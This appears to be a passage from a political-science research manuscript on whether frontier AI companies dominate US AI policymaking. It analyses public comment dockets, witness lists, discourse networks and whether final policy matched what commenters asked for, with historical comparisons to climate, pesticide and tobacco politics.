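*What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), describes a searchable database of the comments. IFP used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from 721 organisations, an average of 6.6 each. It has its own AI policy interests and wrote detailed summaries only for topics that overlap with them.

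IFP divided the organisations into ten types, including frontier developers, other AI companies, industry associations, think tanks, academia, advocacy groups and professional societies. Frontier developers focused more than other organisations on global engagement, infrastructure and deregulation, and tended to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. Other AI companies were more interested in selling to the government and in AI's effects on markets, a difference that a single "technology industry" category would hide.

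About 95 percent of individuals' submissions concerned copyright, often its effect on artists, while infrastructure was among the organisations' most popular topics, with 1,129 recommendations. In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) used a program that groups comments by topic and found a similar division. Individuals were worried about AI's impact on life, while other groups wrote more about developing it. What the docket appears to be about therefore depends on whether researchers count everyone or only organisations.

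The best source for the number of companies is *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), which counted 16 comments from "Big Tech" and 249 from "Small Tech", including venture capital firms. Together these 265 comments equal 35 to 37 percent of the organisations. The full business share must be higher, because the paper classes trade associations and companies outside technology as "civil society". Carvão is a former IBM executive who invests in start-ups and advises them.

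Their civil society category has 9,318 comments, or 97 percent of those they kept. It includes thousands of individuals along with JPMorgan Chase, PepsiCo and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Quoting the 97 percent without explaining the category would suggest that business hardly took part.

The Big Tech group includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the four frontier developers counted at the Senate forums. These four are about 0.5 percent of the organisations that commented, and four comments are 0.04 percent of the docket. These percentages are a poor measure of influence because few companies train frontier models and each normally files one comment. Their share will be tiny in any large docket, however much power they have.

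**Disagreements over the totals**

The reported total for the 2025 docket has changed. Six days after comments closed, the law firm Mintz (2025) reported that OSTP had received 8,755 comments. The White House later announced that it had published more than 10,000, and NITRD, the federal office that hosts them, gives 10,068. NITRD states that the government had removed duplicates and non-responsive submissions but doesn't say how many, so researchers can't use the published file to measure the full size of any letter-writing campaign.

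Counts of organisations also differ. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted about 755 submissions from organisations, and IFP counted 721. Subtracting IFP's 9,313 individuals from the total also gives 755, so IFP probably left out 34 submissions that were hard to classify. The difference barely affects the business share.

### Choosing the denominator

Business supplied 6 percent of the comments in 2023 and 12 percent in 2024, so its role seems to have doubled. But its share of organisations hardly changed. The two figures are related:

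business share of all comments = business share of organisations × organisations' share of all comments

For 2024 this is 0.46 × 0.26 = 0.12. For 2023, when organisations made up only 13 percent of commenters, it is 0.45 × 0.13 = 0.06. The figure appears to double because fewer individuals wrote in.

All comments are the right denominator for measuring who mobilised. Organisations are a better one for comparing a docket with a witness list, because committees mostly invite people who speak for an organisation. Researchers should publish both shares, since a company's critics and defenders could otherwise each cite only the percentage that suits them.

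Business's share of organisations is sensitive to mistakes in classifying individuals. If 2 percent of the 1,262 individuals in the 2023 docket had written on behalf of companies, businesses would make up 108 of the 211 organisations, or 51 percent instead of 45 percent.

**Substantive comments**

A third option is to count only substantive comments, but analysts disagree widely about which ones qualify. In the 2025 docket, IFP judged more than 90 percent of individual submissions (over 8,300 comments) to be extremely short and non-substantive. Carvão and colleagues discarded only 485 comments from the whole docket as unserious, off-topic or too vague.

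One discarded comment read "Please bring some data centers to Utah!" It contains no policy analysis, but it expresses a preference about a real policy question. Filtering for substance is reasonable when the aim is to study evidence, but it favours people who write like policy staff, which makes a docket look more professional than it was.

Length is also an unreliable guide to evidence. Tran and colleagues found that university comments had 2.4 times as many citations as company comments of equal length, and civil society comments had 2.3 times as many. Companies' larger presence among long comments therefore doesn't mean they supplied most of the evidence.

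**Pooling dockets**

When dockets are added together, the largest one can decide the result. If Tran and colleagues' initial collection included all 10,068 comments on the AI Action Plan, that docket alone supplied almost three-quarters of it. Averaging the percentages from each docket avoids this but gives a docket with 20 comments as much weight as one with 10,000, so reporting the dockets separately is safest.

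A pooled collection can still show whether the same commenters keep returning. Tran and colleagues' 2,664 comments came from 1,799 commenters, or about 1.5 comments each. That is more repetition than among the Senate speakers, who averaged fewer than 1.1 appearances each, but the comments were not the work of a small group.

**A baseline from hearings**

The 26 percent baseline for business is a share of congressional witnesses, including private citizens and state and local officials, whom the organisation counts above leave out. Removing them makes the baseline more comparable with the dockets and raises it to 33 percent. By this standard, business was overrepresented among the organisations in both NTIA dockets. A better baseline would come from dockets on other technologies at the same agency.

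Comparing the 2023 docket with a committee's witness list can also show whom the committee passed over. Non-profits made up 41 percent of the organisations in the docket. The six "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024 had 19 witnesses, excluding the state official and the one witness without an organisation. Only two (11 percent) came from non-profits or think tanks, and 12 (63 percent) came from business.

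If the subcommittee had picked witnesses at random from organisations like those in the docket, the chance of it choosing so few non-profits would have been less than 1 percent. Staff don't choose at random, and the hearings covered some different subjects, such as election deepfakes. Even so, a lack of interested non-profits can't explain the gap. At the Senate forums, think tanks and non-profits had 32 percent of the places, much closer to their share of the docket.

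### Australia, Colombia and Canada

Aaronson and Moreno compared the 2024 American docket with consultations in Australia and Colombia. The last row of the table uses rounded national populations.

| | United States, 2024 | Australia, 2023 | Colombia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments received | 326 | 510 | 73 |
| Comments classified | 326 | 447 | 73 |
| Individuals | 74% | 36% | 1% |
| Business share of all classified | 12% | 30% | 25% |
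| Business share of organisations | 46% | 48% | Unclear |
| Time allowed | 5 weeks | 9 weeks | 9 days |
| Comments per million people | 1 | 19 | 1 |

Australia's government received more comments than NTIA, although Australia has less than a tenth of the US population. It gave people more time to comment, published a discussion paper and held 12 meetings, which 549 people attended. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the Robodebt scandal may also have raised the count. During the consultation, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, a programme that had unlawfully used automated tools to reclaim welfare payments. A high count can thus reflect recent news as much as government outreach.

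The meetings had more participants than the docket had comments, but the government didn't publish the participants' names. Another 63 written submissions were confidential. If each meeting participant counts as one contribution, the Australian percentages describe fewer than half of the contributions.

Business made up 46 percent of responding organisations in the United States and 48 percent in Australia, despite the large difference in individual participation. Its share in the 2023 docket was 45 percent. Organisations of different types may therefore respond to AI consultations in fairly stable proportions, though three dockets are too few to establish a rule.

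Aaronson and Moreno's table is a safer source for the Australian figures than their text, because the table's counts add up to the published total. The text puts business associations at 14.3 percent of submissions, but the table lists 30 of 447, or 6.7 percent.

Colombia's ministry used a form that asked for personal details such as ethnicity, disability and sector of work. Of the 73 people who replied, 42 worked in academia and 18 in the private sector, a group that also included unions. These counts are by occupation, and it is difficult to tell which people spoke for an organisation, so the 25 percent in the table is not comparable with the other two business shares. The low turnout is easier to explain, since the ministry gave people nine days to reply and announced the consultation on social media only five days before it closed.

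Canada's consultation on its AI strategy, which drew 11,383 people, shows why researchers should work from the comments themselves. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) compared responses on two topics with the government's AI-assisted summaries. It scored each response by how close it was in meaning to the nearest sentence of the summary and called the lowest-scoring responses "excluded".

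Overall, 15 to 17 percent of respondents were excluded, but that figure means little because about 16 percent of any bell-shaped distribution falls below the cut-off used, one standard deviation below the average. The differences between groups are more informative. On education, the summary excluded 79 percent of people who criticised how schools adopt technology and none of those who wrote about workforce skills. Some of the gap may come from style, since angry comments use different language from official prose, but a researcher who counted opinions from the summary would probably miss much of the opposition.

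### Dockets from 2026

The clearest new docket on frontier AI concerns the security of AI agents. The Federal Register (2026) published the request for information on 8 January, with comments due by 9 March. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) counted over 80 substantive comments filed in March. The request covered attacks on models and the possibility that a model nobody has tampered with could cause harm by pursuing the wrong objective. It would pass the inclusion rule for frontier AI hearings.

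The request that drew 80 comments had a narrower audience than the one that drew 10,068. An artist can answer a broad question about national AI policy without preparation, but few people outside the field can comment on ways to contain an AI agent. A low count in a technical docket is therefore weak evidence that anyone closed it to outsiders. The mix of organisations that commented is more informative, and because the files are public, a researcher can code them the same way as the earlier dockets.

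The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that issued the request, has published its own overview of the responses, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues. Researchers can use it to check their reading of the comments, but the Canadian case is a reason not to take counts from it.

Consultations aimed at experts produce yet another mix. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) drew over 60 submissions on its draft. Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter, so none supplied more than half. The working group promised privacy and summarised the feedback without naming contributors, so outsiders can't check most of the classifications.

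Some important decisions have no public text to comment on. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) wrote in October that the Trump administration had not released its framework for AI models, described in the article's title as a "De Facto AI Model Licensing System". It was unclear which models the framework covered. A study should list such decisions alongside its dockets, just as it lists closed meetings alongside its hearings.

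### Comments written with language models

Language models make comments easier to write, so future counts will be harder to interpret. Arsenault and Kreps (2026), in *Whose voice counts?*, ran an experiment in which participants wrote mock comments on a policy proposal, one group with help from a language model and the other without. Reviewers then rated the comments.

Participants at every education level found writing easier with the model, and reviewers consistently rated their assisted comments higher. But participants didn't report understanding the policy any better with the model. In a summary on the journal's blog, Arsenault and Kreps add that education remained the strongest predictor of understanding.

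The researchers see a chance for less-educated people to write comments that officials take seriously, but they also warn that groups with more resources might use the tools better. The experiment can't settle that concern, because it compared members of the public with different levels of education and did not compare them with professional lobbyists. It also doesn't show how many more people would comment, since the researchers asked everyone in the study to write.

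Language models will help more individuals write comments that pass filters for length and quality. In the 2025 docket, IFP's judgment implies that at most about 930 individuals wrote substantive comments, so the 721 organisations made up at least 44 percent of the substantive total. If language models had helped half of the 9,313 individuals reach that standard, organisations would have made up only 13 percent, even though the same people had written about the same concerns. A researcher could mistake this drop for a sign that AI policy had suddenly opened to the public.

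The second problem is finding campaigns. A language model can write a thousand letters that make the same argument in different words, and the 0.90 similarity test would miss nearly all of them. Comparing meanings instead of characters would catch more, but it would also flag people who independently agree. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes flagging AI-generated near-duplicates from a single source. That requires evidence about the source, such as accounts, submission times or a campaign's instructions, because the text alone can't prove who sent it.

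Organisations are easier to verify than anonymous individuals, so their share will probably remain the more reliable measure, though a coder should still check that an unfamiliar group existed before the docket opened. Counts of individuals should include the total before filtering by length or quality, so that readers can distinguish a change in who commented from a change in how well the comments were written.

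## Testing whether the most frequent voices agree and whether policy follows them

Business supplies a large share of the witnesses at AI hearings and of the organisations that answer requests for comment. To hold a policy monopoly, these companies must also agree on who should decide, because companies that testify often but contradict one another aren't a closed group. Policy must also follow their shared view, because companies that agree but keep losing don't control the issue.

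### Mapping who agrees with whom

Discourse network analysis finds groups of speakers who take the same positions. Leifeld, in *Discourse Network Analysis*, treats a policy debate as a network in which political actors respond to one another's public claims. The method has five steps:

1. Choose the texts and list the claims that speakers dispute.
2. Mark every passage in which a speaker supports or rejects one of the claims.
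3. Make a table with one row per speaker and two columns per claim, one for support and one for rejection. Enter a 1 however often the speaker repeats the point, so that repetition doesn't look like wider agreement.
4. For each pair of speakers, count the positions they share. Any shared position creates a link, and more of them make the link stronger.
5. Look for clusters, which have many links inside them and few to anyone else.

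The usual measure of a cluster's unity is density, the number of links divided by the number possible. It is 1 if every member shares a position with every other member.

Six submissions on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan provide a small example. The positions come from quotations and summaries in Carvão and colleagues, and a dash means that this material gives no clear position.

| Organisation | Federal law should override state AI laws | The law should require AI testing or audits | Government should limit the spread of open-weight models |
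|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Supports | – | – |
| Meta | Supports | – | Rejects |
| Andreessen Horowitz (investor) | Supports | Rejects | – |
| IBM | – | Rejects | Rejects |
| Anthropic | – | Supports | Supports |
| Leadership Conference (civil rights coalition) | – | Supports | – |

Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz share a position on state laws. Andreessen Horowitz and IBM share one on testing, and Meta and IBM share one on open models. These four organisations form a cluster with five of six possible links, a density of 0.83. Anthropic and the Leadership Conference share a different position on testing and form a second cluster, with a density of 1. No link joins the two clusters, and the organisations in five of the eight pairs across them take opposite sides on at least one claim.

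Sorting by affiliation would have put Google, Meta and Anthropic together as frontier developers. Sorting by position separates Anthropic from the other two.

The example also shows how easily gaps in the record and the wording of claims can change a small network. Google and IBM have no link because they have no recorded positions on the same claim, not because they disagree. Anthropic and the Leadership Conference are linked because both supported testing, but Anthropic wanted tests for national security risks and the Leadership Conference wanted audits for bias. If the coder split testing into two claims, their link would disappear. Researchers should therefore fix the list of claims before coding and check whether the clusters remain when the claims are worded more narrowly.

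A test for a policy monopoly must use claims about control over frontier AI, not claims about the technology's benefits or dangers. The network must also include members of Congress and officials, because a policy monopoly links them to the industry.

### Climate testimony in Congress

In *Mapping the ideological networks of American climate politics*, Fisher, Leifeld and Iwaki (2012) applied the method to 71 congressional hearings from 2005 to 2008. They coded 1,096 testimonies and statements, leaving out the question-and-answer sessions. Their main results cover three claims: that legislation should regulate carbon dioxide, that doing so would not hurt the economy, and that legislation should create a market for emissions.

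| | 2005–06, Republican majority | 2007–08, Democratic majority |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 29 | 42 |
| Density among supporters | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Density among opponents | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Pattern | Two separate camps | Smaller, overlapping groups |

In the earlier Congress, Republicans and business groups were in one camp and Democrats and environmental groups were in the other. In the later Congress, many Republicans, companies and scientists joined the supporters, and the remaining opponents had less in common.

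The change of majority complicates this result, because committee leaders choose the witnesses. Fisher and colleagues cite earlier research showing that Democratic Congresses heard from more environmental advocates and mainstream scientists, while Republican ones heard more from business. Some of the new consensus may therefore reflect who was invited, although agreement also grew among the legislators, who don't need an invitation to speak.

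The choice of claims also matters. Fisher and colleagues found that the economic claim accounted for most of the consensus. But *Up and Down With… Polarisation?* (Leifeld and Fisher, 2025) summarises a companion paper by Fisher, Waggle and Leifeld that attributed the shift to agreement on the science and found continuing division over economics and policy tools.

Leifeld and Fisher also followed the debate from 2013 to early 2017, using 1,150 testimonies. They built a new network for each week from the surrounding 50 weeks of testimony and counted disagreements as well as agreements. Polarisation peaked between May and September 2015, during the fight over the Clean Power Plan, which limited emissions from power plants. It then fell, although the same president and Congress remained in office.

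Their polarisation score rises with the number of people taking part, so a period with few participants can look like a consensus. This is a serious problem for frontier AI, where 50 weeks might contain only four to nine hearings. A researcher would need to combine several years or add written comments. An AI study should also report a formal measure of agreement between coders, which neither climate study does.

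Agreement among speakers didn't produce a law either. Fisher and colleagues note that no bill setting a federal climate policy had passed both chambers. A study therefore has to test for agreement and for policy results separately.

### Where AI companies agree and where they split

Carvão and colleagues searched the comments on the AI Action Plan for divisions within the industry. They read 45 submissions closely and used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to classify the whole docket. The model gave each comment a main and a secondary "worldview" from a list of six.

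| Worldview | Main concern | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Speed and light regulation | OpenAI, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
| Responsible AI advocate | Fairness and transparency | Microsoft, IBM, Workday |
| Open AI innovator | Open models and shared data | IBM, Meta, Cloudflare |
| Safety advocate | Catastrophic and long-term risks | Anthropic, Intel |
| Public interest AI | Rights, equity and redress | Electronic Frontier Foundation, Leadership Conference |
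| National security hawk | AI as a strategic asset | Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic |

They concluded that the private sector was "far from monolithic". OpenAI, Meta and Amazon stressed speed, while older companies that sell to businesses, such as IBM and Microsoft, said wider use of AI depended on public trust. Venture capital firms were the most hostile to regulation. Meta and IBM defended open models, but Anthropic wanted export restrictions on some model weights.

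The classification is less solid than the close reading. Carvão and colleagues took the six worldviews from their own earlier work and told the model to choose among them, so the results can't show that these are the right categories. The categories also overlap. The researchers listed competition with China as a sign of an accelerationist, but told the model to label any emphasis on a global AI race as national security. In a trial, Gemini and GPT-4 Turbo agreed on about 85 percent of worldview labels, a figure that isn't corrected for chance.

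*Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that makes such coding easier to check by attaching verbatim quotes to its topic labels. The program produced 15,368 labels and 20,951 quotes from 4,322 submissions to a European Commission consultation on online consumer protection. A reader can compare each label with its quotes, but a study of agreement would also need to code whether the writer was for or against.

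Many of the disagreements that Carvão and colleagues describe concern openness, speed and business strategy. The companies agreed more about control. Large technology companies, investors and trade associations called for federal law to override state rules, and many preferred voluntary standards. An industry can therefore be divided on most subjects and still have the shared view of control that a policy monopoly requires.

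Even this agreement has limits, because the same request for federal law could lead to binding national rules or to almost none. Anthropic wanted the government to require security tests of powerful models, and IBM accepted controls on the riskiest uses. Some companies that opposed state laws wanted a national standard instead, while the investor True Ventures also opposed making developers liable for harm that others cause with the developers' models.

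The paper doesn't count how many companies took each position on control, so nobody can calculate a density from it. The submissions are public, and one researcher could code those from the 16 large technology companies on a few specific claims in a few days. The network should also include think tanks and academics, because witnesses from these groups can share the companies' position, as they did on state laws at the September 2025 House Judiciary hearing.

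### Matching requests to final texts

The best test of whether policy follows the most frequent voices is to compare versions of a text from before and after comments or testimony. The researcher lists every change between the versions, codes what each participant wanted, and calculates how often the changes matched what each group wanted.

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee applied this approach to more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Agencies appeared to change their final rules to suit business commenters but not other groups.

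This is stronger evidence than a resemblance between comments and a finished policy, because the proposed rule shows where the agency started. It still leaves other explanations open, since companies may have supplied better technical information or agencies may have feared that companies would sue. The study could also understate business influence, because a company that persuades an agency before it publishes a proposal doesn't need to seek changes later.

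The three American AI dockets examined earlier came before any draft, so a researcher can only compare the comments with the final document. A match between them has several possible causes:

- The comment persuaded the officials.
- The officials already held that view.
- The commenter knew what officials wanted and repeated it.
- Somebody else persuaded both.
- The match is a coincidence.

In a large docket, policy can match a recommendation by coincidence. Organisations made thousands of recommendations for the AI Action Plan, so almost any plan would have matched some of them. Companies also disagreed with one another, so a decision either for or against open models would have pleased at least one. The test is informative only where companies agree with one another and other groups want something different.

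### Whose concerns reached the AI Action Plan

Karakanta and colleagues compared the topics in the plan with those raised by different groups of commenters. The plan mostly reflected private-sector concerns about security, policies and development, and covered individuals' concerns less.

This fits a policy monopoly, but the method compares topics, not positions. A company that wants to abolish state AI laws and a campaigner who wants to keep them would both write about state laws. The government had also asked for ideas on strengthening American leadership in AI, so a plan on that subject was likely to use much of the same vocabulary as companies that build AI.

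IAPP compared the plan's actual recommendations with the comments from organisations:

| Relation to the comments | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Common request, in the plan | AI education and training, data centres and energy, public–private collaboration |
| Common request, not in the plan | Copyright guidance, a federal privacy law, guardrails for high-risk uses |
| In the plan, but not a major theme of the comments | Opposition to "woke AI", tighter export controls, pressure on states over their AI rules |

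Individuals lost most clearly on copyright, which almost all of them had raised. But many organisations, including some that otherwise supported the administration's approach, also wanted privacy legislation and guardrails. Officials seem to have had priorities of their own, since the policy included subjects that few commenters stressed.

The entry on state rules conflicts with Carvão and colleagues, who found that companies repeatedly asked for federal law to override state rules. IAPP looked for trends across all the organisations, whereas 31 of the 45 submissions that Carvão and colleagues read closely came from technology companies, investors and industry associations. One researcher could therefore count this part of the plan as a win for industry, and another could count it as the administration's own idea. Counting each group's requests separately would avoid the problem.

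### The response to comments on open model weights

*Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson, 2025) examines how NTIA used the comments in its 2024 docket. Most commenters supported open models, although many also described risks. The only sign Aaronson found that the agency had considered the comments was a speech by its head, Alan Davidson, six days before comments closed. He said the agency had already learned to compare the risks of open models with those that exist without them.

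Aaronson writes at one point that NTIA's final report included no details about the public response, and at another that it "barely referred" to the comments. A researcher could check which is correct by searching the report and its notes for every commenter's name and counting the citations by affiliation. Aaronson also tried to interview NTIA's staff, but the agency cancelled the meeting. In a later comparison of the United States, Australia and Colombia, Aaronson and Moreno concluded that officials in all three countries failed to respond to what they heard.

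Yet the commenters largely got the outcome they wanted. NTIA (2024) announced recommendations "embracing openness" in AI, along with active monitoring of the risks. An agency can agree with most commenters without explaining how it used their comments, so poor feedback doesn't prove that it ignored them.

The policy was closer to the majority view in the docket than to public opinion. Aaronson cites a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people in which 23 percent supported making powerful models open source and 47 percent opposed it. The question mentioned biological weapons, which may have increased the opposition, but public opinion probably still differed from the majority view in the docket.

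This is weak evidence that frontier developers hold a policy monopoly. Individuals wrote three-quarters of the comments, and open models can strengthen competitors of companies that keep their models closed. But OpenAI told NTIA that open and closed models could safely coexist, so the outcome wasn't clearly a loss for the company.

### Tracing testimony into bills

Bosley, Esterling and Park (2026), in *From Debate to Statute*, use a language model to match testimony to changes in a bill. The method has three stages. A program first lists every difference between the versions before and after committee consideration and separates the hearing transcript into speeches. The model then groups related edits into policy changes. Finally, it finds the speeches relevant to each change and scores them from 0 to 3 on three questions:

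- How early did the speaker raise the issue?
- How much did the speech add?
- How closely does it correspond to the change?

Multiplying the three scores gives a speech's influence weight. For example, on a change about licensing the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste site, a speech by a Heritage Foundation witness scored 2, 3 and 3, for a weight of 18, while a speech by another witness scored 2 on all three, for a weight of 8.

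Bosley and colleagues then calculate a concentration index from the weights. For the Yucca Mountain change it was 0.32, which gives an effective number of about three speeches, although the model had classified 39 as relevant. The same calculation for an AI bill would show whether a few witnesses accounted for most of the matches, even if the panel was varied.

Bosley and colleagues have so far tested the method on one bill, the Nuclear Waste Policy Amendments Act of 2017, with 112 speeches and nine changes. Technical changes matched testimony better than symbolic or organisational ones. Witnesses' descriptions of the problem appeared in the bill more often than their exact words. The analysis cost about 5 to 10 cents, so a researcher could afford to repeat it for thousands of bills. But they say the scores need systematic validation first.

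The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved its amended text on 28 June 2017, though it only filed its formal report later. The hearing took place on 26 September, so the testimony almost certainly didn't cause the committee's changes. Witnesses may have been responding to a bill they had already read, which would produce the same matches even though the bill had influenced the testimony.

Researchers can turn this problem into a check by deliberately matching a bill with testimony given after the committee's vote, or with a hearing on a different bill, and seeing how high the scores are. Only scores well above that level would suggest influence. For AI bills, the date to use is when the committee approved the bill, not when it issued its report.

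### Views that disappear in summaries

Officials facing thousands of comments may read only a summary, so critics can lose their influence before anyone makes a decision. Canada's consultation on its AI strategy is a rare chance to measure this because the original responses are available. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* reports that 83 percent of respondents were individuals and that the government used language models, with human oversight, to identify and summarise common themes.

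Mahajan found that critics of educational technology were largely missing from one of the official summaries, and also tested whether the summaries did better than chance. Mahajan scored each six-sentence summary by how close in meaning the responses were to it on average. For comparison, Mahajan drew six respondents at random, scored their answers as if they were the summary, and repeated this 2,000 times.

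| Topic | Official summary | Random responses |
|---|---|---|
| Education and skills | 0.514 | 0.565 |
| Safe AI and public trust | 0.533 | 0.579 |

The official summaries scored 9 and 8 percent lower than the random selections. On trust, 88 percent of a group that distrusted the technology and its oversight fell below the cut-off for being represented.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the government. Six real responses are in the public's own style and may be longer than six official sentences, and both differences could raise their score. Mahajan acknowledges that a random selection wouldn't make a coherent policy document. But style alone is unlikely to explain why the losses were so uneven between groups. Short responses and unusual views were also more likely to disappear.

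A summary like this could make policy resemble the industry's requests without any lobbying. Companies write long submissions in policy language that is easy to reuse in a summary, while angry individuals write short ones. The study doesn't show that this happened, since it measured the summaries and not Canada's later decisions.

### Whether officials already agreed with industry

The strongest alternative to the explanation that industry shaped the AI Action Plan is that the administration already wanted the same things. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 promised to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, before the request for comments in February and the plan's release in July. The comments therefore can't explain the plan's general direction, though they may have affected its details.

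The starting position determines how much a match is worth:

| Officials at the start | Final decision | Evidence about industry's influence at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with industry | Unchanged | Almost none |
| Disagreed with industry | Moved towards industry | Strong, if other groups wanted something else |
| Disagreed with industry | Unchanged | Points against influence |
| Agreed with industry | Moved away from industry | Other people were able to prevail |

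Most of the AI Action Plan belongs in the top row, while the proposed moratorium on state AI laws belongs in the bottom row. The White House supported the moratorium and many companies wanted federal law to override state rules, but the Senate removed it almost unanimously. That vote is better evidence about the limits of industry's power than matching topics, however many there are.

Early agreement between officials and the industry doesn't rule out industry influence, however. In a successful policy monopoly, officials already share the industry's view, so nobody needs to persuade them in a public docket. Aaronson and Moreno argue that officials who struggle to understand AI tend to rely on the academics and business leaders who developed it or invested in it. If so, the important influence came before the request for comments, through advice, appointments and private meetings.

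A change of administration helps separate the two explanations. Policy should change with the party in power if officials simply follow their own politics, but if a stable group controls the issue, its main positions should survive an election. The record so far is mixed. Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI on the first day of the new term, and the later plan left out guardrails for high-risk uses. But both administrations supported open models and worker training in their policy documents.

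Neither of those surviving positions puts developers in charge of frontier AI. A more informative test would follow a few specific questions through both administrations, such as whether testing is compulsory and who is liable for harm, and compare each decision with what developers had requested beforehand. Researchers can obtain some early drafts and officials' calendars through freedom of information requests, and these would help show who spoke to whom before the public process began.

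## Deciding when the measures together show a policy monopoly

The measures can contradict one another. Hearings may be spread across many committees while a few companies supply most of the witnesses, or most witnesses may be critics while policy keeps following the industry's requests. An analyst who decides which measures matter after seeing the results can reach almost any verdict. Before collecting the data, the analyst should therefore write down which results would support each verdict.

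### Four states and the patterns they predict

| Measure | Closed monopoly | Monopoly breaking down | Open contest | No settled subsystem yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearings per year | Low or steady | Rising over several years | High and steady | Rising from almost none |
| Venues | One or two hold most hearings | New bodies join and the leader's share falls | Many, mostly the same ones each year | Many, often different ones each year |
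| Witnesses | The industry, its partner agency and allied specialists, who return often | Critics and affected groups take a growing share | Regulars from opposing sides | Many academics, few agency officials, few people who return |
| Tone on control | Mostly supportive | Moves from supportive to challenging | Steadily divided | Mostly neither |

The entry on academics in the last column is based on Dye, who found that academics' share of witnesses is highest when an issue is new. Academics testified at 21 percent of all congressional hearings between 1969 and 2021, so finding them at most hearings on one subject would be unusual.

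Weible (2008) similarly divides subsystems into unitary, adversarial and collaborative types. A unitary subsystem is close to a closed monopoly. The other two count as open contests here, because opposing groups can share an issue without much hostility.

Several states predict the same pattern on at least one measure:

| States | Pattern they share | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Closed monopoly and open contest | A steady number of hearings | Whether opponents testify regularly |
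| Closed monopoly and no settled subsystem | Few hearings, at least at first | Whether officials keep making decisions on the issue |
| Breaking down and open contest | Many venues and many critics | Whether the shares are still changing |
| Breaking down and no settled subsystem | More hearings and new venues each year | Whether one venue dominated an earlier period |
| Open contest and no settled subsystem | Many venues and varied witnesses | Whether the same committees and organisations return |

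The fourth overlap causes the most trouble with a new technology. A monopoly can't collapse unless it existed, so an analyst who sees the number of hearings rise has to find an earlier period of control before calling the change a collapse.

Assigning probabilities to the patterns shows how far each finding can narrow down the possible states. Suppose an analyst studying a hypothetical technology writes down the first two rows below in advance, treats the four states as equally likely, and then observes both findings.

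| | Closed monopoly | Breaking down | Open contest | No settled subsystem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of hearings in many committees | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Chance that few organisations return | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Probability after both findings | 1% | 28% | 16% | 55% |

The last row divides each product by the sum of the products, 1.01. The spread of hearings alone would cut the probability of a closed monopoly from 25 to 4 percent but would leave the other three states, which the second finding separates, nearly equal at 30 to 35 percent each.

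Multiplying the chances is valid only if the two findings are independent within each state. They probably aren't, because a committee new to an issue tends to invite witnesses who are also new to it. The 55 percent figure therefore overstates the strength of the combined evidence.

### Testing the table on pesticides, smoking and farm support

The table needs testing on issues with a known outcome, and Baumgartner and Jones's book supplies two in pesticides and smoking.

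**Pesticides**

In 1957, Department of Agriculture officials persuaded others that they could eradicate the fire ant, and the government sprayed almost the entire South from the air. Baumgartner and Jones write that two decades later the public linked pesticides with cancer and toxic waste. By then President Nixon had moved pesticide regulation to the new Environmental Protection Agency, which banned most uses of the insecticide DDT in 1972.

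The venue measure broadly fits this history. *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress* found that the set of committees holding hearings on its four issues, including pesticides, changed considerably. Jones and colleagues found that new committees often claim an issue when its public definition changes.

The agriculture committees kept authority over the main pesticide law, so a count of venues would exaggerate how much control they had lost. An analyst should therefore record separately which committee can rewrite the governing statute.

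**Smoking**

*Smoking, Public Policy, and Public Opinion* describes an "iron triangle" of Congress, the Agriculture Department, and tobacco growers and manufacturers. Growers received price supports under the New Deal, and members of Congress from tobacco states sat on or chaired important committees.

In January 1964 the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. Eleven days later the Federal Trade Commission proposed warnings on cigarette packs and in advertisements. Congress overrode the proposal in 1965 with a law that required a modest caution on packs and none in advertisements, according to Berkeley Media Studies Group's *Tobacco*.

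In 1965 the industry had just won the most important decision, but an analyst would have seen rising attention, a new agency and an increasingly negative image, and might have concluded that the monopoly was breaking down. The table should therefore require at least one binding decision against the controlling group's wishes before an analyst declares a breakdown.

A new restriction doesn't automatically meet that requirement. The Cato Institute's *Bootleggers Baptists Televangelists* takes its name from laws against Sunday liquor sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because they hurt legal competitors. It finds several similar alliances in the history of tobacco regulation. To tell whether an industry lost, the analyst has to compare the restriction with what the industry's companies requested beforehand.

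Later evidence on tobacco is just as easy to misread:

- In 1994 the federal workplace safety agency opened hearings on a proposed rule covering smoking at work. They drew more than 115,000 comments, most of which the tobacco industry had solicited. A simple count would have made this look like an outpouring from the general public.
- Givel (2006), in *Failure to Change through Multiple Policy Instruments and Venues*, covers the tobacco industry's position in the states from 1990 to 2003. As the title indicates, using many venues did not produce change.
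- Witnesses differed sharply between committees. A U.S. House of Representatives record of an Agriculture Committee hearing on tobacco lists several growers and an executive of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. At a Judiciary Committee hearing, a U.S. House of Representatives transcript shows the chair introducing witnesses for public health, people harmed by asbestos and victims of tobacco. Pooling the two lists would suggest a balanced debate that neither committee held.

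Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration broad authority over tobacco in 2009, 45 years after the Surgeon General's report. The signs in 1964 that the tobacco policy monopoly would break down were not exactly false, but they were almost no help in predicting when.

**Farm support**

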